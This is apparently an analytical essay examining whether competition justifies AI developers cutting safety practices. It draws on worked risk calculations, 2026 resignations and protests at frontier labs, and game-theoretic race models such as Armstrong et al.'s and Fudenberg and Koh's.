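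Benton, who knew Anthropic's safety work well, thinks it is partly luck that the company has not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Some developers probably are still safer than others, but Anthropic's opinion of itself is poor evidence that it is one of them. If Anthropic would object to OpenAI cutting its tests because OpenAI considered Anthropic less trustworthy, then Anthropic needs better evidence than its own assurance to cut tests for the same reason. Outside assessors with access to several companies might provide that evidence.

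### Does the practice in question matter?

Nearly everything above concerns slowing down as a whole. Amodei uses the argument against stopping development, not against testing models or guarding their weights.

Some safety practices even protect a developer's lead, and model security is the clearest case. If a company loosened its controls on its model weights to save its researchers time, and a rival then stole the weights, the company would lose the lead it was trying to keep. A company that cites its rivals as a reason against a safety practice should therefore be able to say how many days or how much compute the practice takes, and how that would change its chance of leading.

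### A worked example

Suppose two developers are equally likely to lead. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the more careful one leads and keeps a certain practice, 12% if it leads without the practice, and 20% if its rival leads. If the careful developer keeps the practice, the overall risk is the average of 10% and 20%, or 15%.

If the developer drops the practice, the risk when it leads rises by two points. Let *q* be its new chance of leading. The overall risk is then 12*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20 − 8*q*, which is below 15 only if *q* is above 0.625. Dropping the practice therefore reduces the risk only if it raises the developer's chance of leading by more than 12.5 percentage points.

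| What happens | Chance that the careful developer leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if its rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the practice | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| It drops the practice and gains 10 points | 60% | 12% | 20% | 15.2% |
| It drops the practice and gains 20 points | 70% | 12% | 20% | 14.4% |
| It drops the practice and its rival drops one too | 50% | 12% | 24% | 18% |

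In the last row, the rival has responded by dropping a practice of its own. Its risk rises to 24%, and the odds return to even. Each developer has now dropped a practice without improving its odds, and the overall risk is 18%, three points higher than at the start.

Let *p* be the developer's chance of leading with the practice in place, *a* the risk if it leads with the practice, *b* the risk if it leads without it, and *r* the risk if its rival leads. As long as *r* is greater than *b*, dropping the practice lowers the overall risk only if it raises the developer's chance of leading by more than *p*(*b* − *a*)/(*r* − *b*). With the numbers above, that threshold is 0.5 × 2/8, or 0.125.

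The result depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is, which the developer is badly placed to judge. If the rival's risk were 14% instead of 20%, the developer would have to raise its chance of leading by 50 points, so it would only break even if it became certain to lead. At 12% or less, dropping the practice could never help. If the rival's risk were 40%, a gain of about 3.6 points would be enough. A developer that exaggerates how careless its rival is can therefore make a bad decision look responsible.

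The developer's starting position also matters. A developer with an 80% chance of leading would have to gain 20 points, making its lead certain, just to break even. With a 20% chance, it would come out ahead with any gain over 5 points. The leading company, which has the most to lose from its own mistake, therefore has less reason to use the argument than a careful company that is behind, although in practice leaders use it too.

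The rival can make the same calculation. It thinks it is the more careful developer, with a risk of 10% to the other's 20%, so it reaches the same threshold and may drop a practice for the same reason. Suppose each is right about itself and wrong about the other, so that both have a risk of 10% with their practices and 12% without. If both drop a practice, each believes it is protecting the world from the other, but the overall risk rises from 10% to 12%.

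The example favours the argument from rivals because only the leader can cause a catastrophe in it. In reality, a careless company in second place could also release a dangerous model or lose control of one. Overtaking such a company doesn't remove the danger it poses, so taking the lead would reduce the overall risk by less than it does in the example.

### The race to the top

Amodei has a further reason for wanting to lead, which he calls the "race to the top". In his November essay he explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and putting pressure on other companies to adopt them, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Rivals can use published safety methods, and they may copy practices that attract good staff.

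For example, when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Eleven companies adopted a safety framework after Anthropic did, which is some outside evidence for this. It is weaker evidence that they became more careful, because publishing a framework is easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

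Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic, by building ever more capable models to stay influential, encourages others to speed up as well as to copy its safety work. He thinks even the best current safety standards are woefully inadequate, so the safety gains don't justify the added speed. Amodei partly agrees. He says that a leading company has more power to raise others' standards but that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. If it does, a developer has less need to lower its own standards in order to come first.

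The race to the top also fits badly with the premise that rivals will carry on in the same way whatever a developer does, because it assumes that they respond. Rivals that copy a leader's good practices may also follow it in dropping them. Suppose, in the worked example, that keeping the practice led the rival to adopt a similar one, cutting the rival's risk from 20% to 16%. The overall risk would fall to 13%. If dropping the practice left the rival at 20%, the developer would then have to gain more than 37.5 points, instead of 12.5, to justify dropping it. A company should therefore be more cautious about weakening its safety practices the more influence it believes it has over rivals.

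### The dissent of autumn 2026

On 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He worked on pre-training and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said their safety work could not withstand the pressure to move fast, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards clearly kept going because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Finally, he argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. This last point would stand even if all four premises were true, because a company might be right that the world is safer with it in the lead and still have no right to take that risk on everyone else's behalf.

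Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He said the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Hubinger's candour is to his credit, but his admission weakens the case for wanting Anthropic to lead. The smaller the difference in danger between the careful developer and its rival, the more ground the careful one must gain to justify cutting a safety practice.

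David Robinson criticised how OpenAI works day to day. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He called its culture "broken" and repeated the charge to NPR in Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

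OpenAI releases models in stages and improves its safeguards when problems appear. Robinson thought that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted OpenAI to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Competition may explain the rush, but Robinson's objection to trial and error would also apply to a developer with no rivals.

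Five days later, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, asked staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He had told the UN Security Council in September that these companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In his appeal, he acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He can also offer an alternative in LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

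A researcher deciding whether to follow his advice faces a small version of the argument from rivals, which is that someone less careful will replace them if they leave. As in the larger argument, the replacement may not be less careful, and the researcher may have less influence than they think. Amodei himself says that companies change when they lose people they want to hire, which suggests that departures can matter. But if only the most worried employees leave, the people who remain will be those least likely to object.

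The broadest protest came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, campaigners for a pause and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

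Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the center's three charges: that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, described the common concern as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Hendrycks is attacking the premise that the world is better off with Anthropic in front. The signatories singled out Anthropic because it sells itself as the safe company, so the statement is not evidence that its rivals are any safer.

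Amodei defends Anthropic's record in his November essay. He admits to many mistakes but believes the record as a whole vindicates the strategy, and he says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also describes voluntary steps towards the rules he wants governments to impose. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

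David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among the technology figures who argued in September that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up. But on the night of Amodei's first essay, according to Berkowitz, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, it would show that their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules for their own benefit. Karpf, who has little else in common with Sacks, also thinks that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic.

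A company's refusal to slow down unilaterally would not prove Sacks right, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might still fear that rivals would take advantage if it went first. But Amodei's position makes the challenge harder to dismiss, because he says that American companies have a lead and can give up some of it. In September he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals did the same, but he left limits on the pace of development to coordination between companies, with government support.

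## The basic racing model

In the worked example of a careful developer and its rival, the danger from each was fixed. In a race, developers choose how careful to be, and their choice depends on what they expect the others to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice, and much later work extends its model. The model can be solved by hand to find exactly how careful a leading developer can be and still win.

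### Setting up the race

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, *µ*. Each team also picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.

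The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins every team equally.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", a measure of how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity towards a rival it admires, for example if coming second would bankrupt it.

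Capability and safety are measured on the same scale. Complete safety lowers a developer's score by one point, so a developer with a lead of 0.2 could adopt a fifth of complete safety before losing that lead.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Two teams know each other's capability, and the leader has an advantage of Δ. If the leader picks a safety level *s*, the laggard can overtake only by lowering its own safety level below *s* − Δ. If it only just overtakes, it wins, and its safety level and expected payoff are both almost *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.

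The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps the laggard behind, which is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result in the same notation.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. At half enmity it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. A level of 0.5 would be too high, because the laggard could then win with a safety level of just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it stayed behind. This leader can choose complete safety without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it only when enmity is 0.2 or less.

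The laggard also chooses a safety level. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which generalises the model, shows that this level is 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. At full enmity, the laggard therefore takes no precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and half enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2, so their scores are equal. The leader wins the tie but would lose if it added any more safety.

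The leader can slow down for safety by as much as its lead plus however much the laggard slows down, up to the point of complete safety. Amodei's claim that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead is the special case of full enmity, in which the laggard thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the laggard thinks a disaster would be worse than losing, the leader can slow down by more than its lead.

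Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the inequality above depends only on the laggard's enmity, not the leader's. A leader that wants room for safety should therefore worry about how threatening its victory looks to the team behind it, much as Jervis advised frightened states to reassure one another.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the teams might have. They compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability (even its own), each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

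| Teams | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. When *µ* is 2, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions before falling behind. Extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at one half, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging teams to merge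 is the more useful policy.

A high *µ* means that talent and resources mostly determine who wins, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. The last two rows of the table show the effect of halving *µ*.

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, weighs two effects of cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. The two effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). For two teams with *µ* = 2 and full enmity, this gives complete safety.

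If the teams learn all the capabilities, some of them discover that they are nearly equal. A small cut in safety would then decide the winner, so both cut a great deal. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful. The winner then takes large risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. When *µ* is high, this happens less often than a close race. When *µ* and enmity are both low, as in the last row, public information is safer than private information because even a modest visible lead is enough for complete safety.

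Frontier developers can test each other's released models, so they are closest to the last column. The dangerous knowledge in this model is about capability. Nobody in it can see a rival's safety level and respond, so the model gives no reason to hide how much a developer spends on safety, or for outside evaluators to keep all their results secret.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the result depends on how much luck is involved. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. They added a "decisiveness" parameter. When it is high, a small advantage almost guarantees victory, and luck matters more as it falls. In one set of simulations (with enmity at 0.9), public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, both teams became much more careful because cutting corners helped a close rival so little.

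They illustrate this with historical cases, one for each combination of close or distant and public or secret. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given low priority to the speed of America's satellite programme. The launch publicly revealed a close race, and he changed course. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. The cases fit the model, but they were chosen to fill its categories, so they illustrate it without testing it.

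### The SAFE or UNSAFE game

Real developers make many decisions about safety during a race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this as a game with many rounds, in which each player chooses SAFE or UNSAFE each round. SAFE play costs money, and UNSAFE play is faster by a factor *v*. The players split a small income each round according to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. An unsafe player may also suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The probability is *p* for a player that is never safe, and half that for one that is unsafe half the time.

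The players use one of three strategies:

- Always play SAFE.
- Always play UNSAFE.
- Play SAFE in the first round, then copy whatever the rival did in the previous round.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever is doing better, instead of assuming that players reason their way to the best reply. Safe play survives if imitation favours it over constant unsafe play.

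Suppose first that the prize is near and is worth far more than the income earned along the way. Two players share the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe players reach it sooner, so they earn *v* times as much per round if they escape disaster. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe players when 1 > (1 − *p*)*v*, or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Safe play needs a higher risk than this to spread. A safe player wins half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe player and half against an unsafe one, sooner in both cases, and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, safe play does better when

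½ > (1 − *p*) × *v* × 1½

so *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe play is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is below 33%, the players earn most if they all play unsafe, and they do. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that they play safe. In between, they would all be better off playing safe, but they race anyway. With five players, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe player can take the prize from everyone else.

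Copying the rival doesn't help in a short race. By the time a conditional player retaliates, its unsafe rival is already ahead, and matching the rival's speed cannot close the gap. Han and colleagues also let an inspector catch unsafe players and take away their income for that round. Losing one or even several rounds' income doesn't change either threshold, because the income is trivial compared with the prize.

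When the prize is far off, the income matters more and retaliation works. With Han and colleagues' illustrative values and no inspector, always playing SAFE beats constant unsafe play only if the risk of disaster is above 64%, while the conditional strategy does so above 25%. The 25% figure is somewhat generous because it assumes that a conditional player who copies an unsafe rival and loses escapes any disaster. If the disaster ruins both players, the figure is 50%.

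Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, because the players are more cautious than is good for them. But they measure social welfare by the players' average payoff, which leaves out everyone outside the race. If the technology could harm the public, including those people would make risk-taking the best policy in fewer cases.

The game also assumes that every player is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the players on networks in which a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. This made unsafe play considerably less common in both short and long races. A regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, made hardly any difference. Frontier developers are few and all compete with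 one another, so the original game probably describes them better than these networks do.

### Sharing the prize

If a laggard's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, one remedy is to make losing less painful. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a promise to the Armstrong model.

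The winner donates a share *τ* of the prize. Companies may value donated money less than money they keep, so the model includes a "donation enmity", *d*, on the same scale as ordinary enmity. At *d* = 0, a company values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at *d* = 1, it values the donation no more than a disaster. The clause reduces the value of winning from 1 to 1 − *τd*. It also multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), which is less than 1 if *d* is less than 1.

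The leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 chose a safety level of 0.4. If *d* is 0.2 and the companies pledge half the prize, enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.72. A pledge of about 65% is enough for complete safety. The leader then keeps about a third of the prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87 because it values most of what it gives away and no longer faces a 60% chance of disaster.

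Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed it, so no company makes a sacrifice alone. They find that companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. Even after the companies know who is ahead, some version of the clause benefits all of them if donation enmity is no higher than one half and the leader isn't already completely safe, since a completely safe leader has no reason to sign.

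The clause would be hard to enforce, since a company with such enormous profits might be able to obstruct the courts. It also addresses only the part of enmity that sharing can reduce. Bova and colleagues say the prize could be market share or economic power instead of profit, but it has to be something the winner can divide. A promise to donate profits to charity would do little to reassure a laggard that fears military domination.

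### What the results assume

Four assumptions do most of the work in the basic model:

- Safety always costs speed.
- There is one winner, and the highest score always wins.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster, which happens once and ruins everyone equally.
- Each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others chose.

Suppose complete safety lowered a developer's score by *k* points instead of one. The same derivation then gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. Halving *k* therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead or halving enmity. If safety did not lower the score, or raised it, the leader could choose complete safety however small its lead. Customers and courts can offset part of the loss, but some of it is harder to recover. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but also less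 useful. How much frontier developers' practices slow them down is an empirical question that cannot be settled using a model with a single quantity called "safety".

The race generally becomes safer when the winner is no longer certain. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, both teams choose complete safety when the outcome depends almost entirely on luck. The race may also be perpetual, as Askell and colleagues describe, with companies competing to stay ahead. They would still have a reason to hurry while the gap between them was small, but a company well ahead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

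The race is more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster. A careful team then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. When nobody knows any team's capability, the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that if winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, each team chooses 45% less safety than when only the winner matters (unless it previously had more than enough reason to choose complete safety). A long lead is also less reassuring if the laggard can deploy something dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of work a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

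Who suffers from a disaster also matters. If it ruined only the company that caused it, a laggard would have a reason to hang back and let the leader take the risk. For example, if the loser kept half the value of the prize whenever the winner failed, then with full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader could raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.47. Newer models focus on catastrophes that harm everyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), such a catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy, however large it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much this shared hazard adds to the incentive to race.

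The disaster could be extinction, but Bova and colleagues note that an accident followed by a complete ban on the technology would also leave every company with nothing. Most accidents are smaller, though, and companies that survive one can change their behavior, as the response to the Hugging Face attack showed. A game with a single disaster at the end leaves out this learning.

The model also leaves out any response to a rival's restraint, since the teams choose at the same time. Han and colleagues allow players to respond, but only by following a fixed rule. People may behave differently from either kind of player. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to both their opponent's last move and their own position, choosing the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

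## How rivals respond when one developer holds back

When a developer slows down, its rivals can slow down too, speed up, or carry on as before. The argument from rivals rests on the assumption that they will carry on. In several recent models, developers respond to one another. The results differ, mostly because the models differ on what a developer gains by waiting.

### Complements and substitutes

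Two parties' choices are strategic complements if one doing more of something gives the other a reason to do more of it too, and strategic substitutes if it gives the other a reason to do less. Prices in neighbouring shops are usually complements, because a price cut in one puts pressure on the other to follow. Countries' oil outputs are usually substitutes, because when one country pumps less, the price rises and its competitors have a reason to pump more.

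When one AI developer slows down, its rivals slow down too if the developers' speeds are complements, but speed up and offset part of the slowdown if they are substitutes.

Which applies depends on how a rival's restraint changes what a developer gains by racing. In the assurance game with the payoffs given earlier, a developer loses one point by racing if its rival holds back and gains one point if its rival races, so speeds are complements. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains one point by racing whether or not its rival holds back. In chicken, a developer gains by racing only if its rival holds back, so speeds are substitutes. A developer that says its rivals will race whatever it does is therefore describing a prisoner's dilemma.

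### Promises that rivals believe

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. According to a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of the companies can end up better off.

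How rivals respond depends heavily on whether they believe the developer will hold back. Each company was racing because that was its best response to the others, so a company that only announces restraint has a reason to break its promise, and its rivals know this. A government project that put safety ahead of speed might be easier to believe. The researchers expect that such a project would make private competitors more cautious as well.

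The model also explains why companies might race towards something they expect to harm them. Once there are more than a critical number of competitors, AGI has a negative expected value for every company, yet they all continue because a catastrophe would hit a company just as hard if it dropped out. As Dziuda puts it, companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Competition can also make companies deploy too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage to going first can lead companies to deploy prematurely, but that they may instead delay in order to learn from a rival's experiments for free. In that case, a developer that holds back might give its rival more reason to go first, because the rival would have nobody to learn from.

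### When a shared hazard sustains restraint

The promise in the previous model has to be binding. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking developers would restrain themselves without a binding promise. Each developer can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, *g*, which is less than 1. When the more capable developer gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does.

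A developer's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two thresholds:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)**, developers cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- **Between the two thresholds**, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves.
- **Above (1 − *g*)*α***, pacing can sustain itself but constant racing cannot.

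The lower threshold is the extra profit growth that both developers get when they both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, they would choose to race even if they trusted each other completely. The upper threshold is what one developer gains by pulling ahead of safety while its rival's behaviour stays the same. If the hazard is larger than that, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races.

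Fudenberg and Koh give an example between the thresholds, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9. Two developers that are level each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace forever and 0.34 if both race forever. But a developer with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival races, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Both prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game.

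Even when developers successfully pace themselves to match progress in safety, the leader gives up its lead. The developer behind races until it catches up, and then both slow to the pace of safety work. So a rival that speeds up after the leader slows down may still accept restraint once it has caught up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never slows down, because it would lose too much by waiting.

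This assumes that each developer can see how capable the other's models are, but developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it. During the delay a developer can race unnoticed, and by the time its rival reacts it has a lasting lead. When the hazard is between the thresholds, the developers can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. By their formula, reducing a constant hazard in the example from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest tolerable delay to about a seventh of its length. An embedded evaluator who reported on internal models would shorten the delay and make pacing easier to sustain.

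More transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider developers that cannot restart once they stop. When the hazard is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. Industry leaders have described their own preferences this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed.

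If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, the race ends at or before the point where a developer would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. If they are slow to learn of a stop, both may race until disaster strikes. If each also suspects that the other might be a company that never stops, the outcome depends on trust. When trust is low, disaster is certain. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. Faster detection can then make matters worse, because each developer loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and neither stops if both wait. Once detection is fast enough, early stopping becomes possible again.

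### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, comes closest to supporting the argument from rivals. In its model, AGI costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, it is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. If it is unsafe, both sides lose *D*. Deploying first is therefore worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The difference is *πV* − *I*, which doesn't include *D*, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision.

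For example, let *π* be 80%, *I* be 10 and *D* be 400. A developer prefers to go first if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it can expect to profit only if AGI is worth more than 112.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where each side deploys even though it expects to lose. If *D* doubles, the upper limit rises to 212.5 and the lower limit doesn't change.

The incentive to go first is stronger if a developer thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 80% and the rival's at 70%. Letting the rival go first would add 40 to the expected harm, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the developer would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the developers most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry.

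However, the calculation only compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy now, at the same stage of safety research. It leaves out the option of both waiting, which would make their AI more likely to be safe and make the size of the catastrophe matter again. Tan accepts that a large enough danger can sustain cooperation before a race begins, but argues that once a race has begun, each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That is the first premise of the argument from rivals, so the model can't independently support it, though it does show how much follows if the premise is true. The model also suggests a remedy, because neither side would gain by going first if the loser received half of AGI's value.

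### The prize and the shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, tries to quantify the race. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Three identical developers each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research. Each devotes another 5% to safety and uses the rest to serve customers.

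A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a business worth one unit, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three units. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

Suppose one of three developers is deciding whether to arrive a month later. The delay would lower its expected payoff by 0.25% because its money comes later and by 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. The danger would fall at only that developer, so it would get a third of the benefit that a month's delay by all three would bring. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if a month's delay by all three would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added together) by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three wait and nobody's odds change,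 so a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

Two forces separate these figures. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the shared hazard, because each developer ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Gan removes them in turn:

| What drives the developers | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
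| The contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| The shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest before the shared hazard closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it afterward closes only 39%. The average is 65%, but there is no single correct way to divide the gap between the contest and the shared hazard because their effects multiply each other.

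The 18 months of racing is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers give half of their compute to research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model calculates the 69 months and the split between the forces, and both depend on these assumptions. If a head start mattered half as much, racing developers would give 8% of their compute to research and take 29 months. If it mattered twice as much, they would give 95% and take under 15 months.

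The result also depends on the assumed danger. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share of the gap would fall from 65% to 44%. If the chance were below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would produce the assumed behaviour, because impatience and the shared hazard already push developers past 50%. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although these don't assume a race at full speed.

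Delay also helps only if developers learn about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing from safety research, waiting would just prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one developer to a lower research share and lets its two rivals respond:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopt the lower share |
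|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

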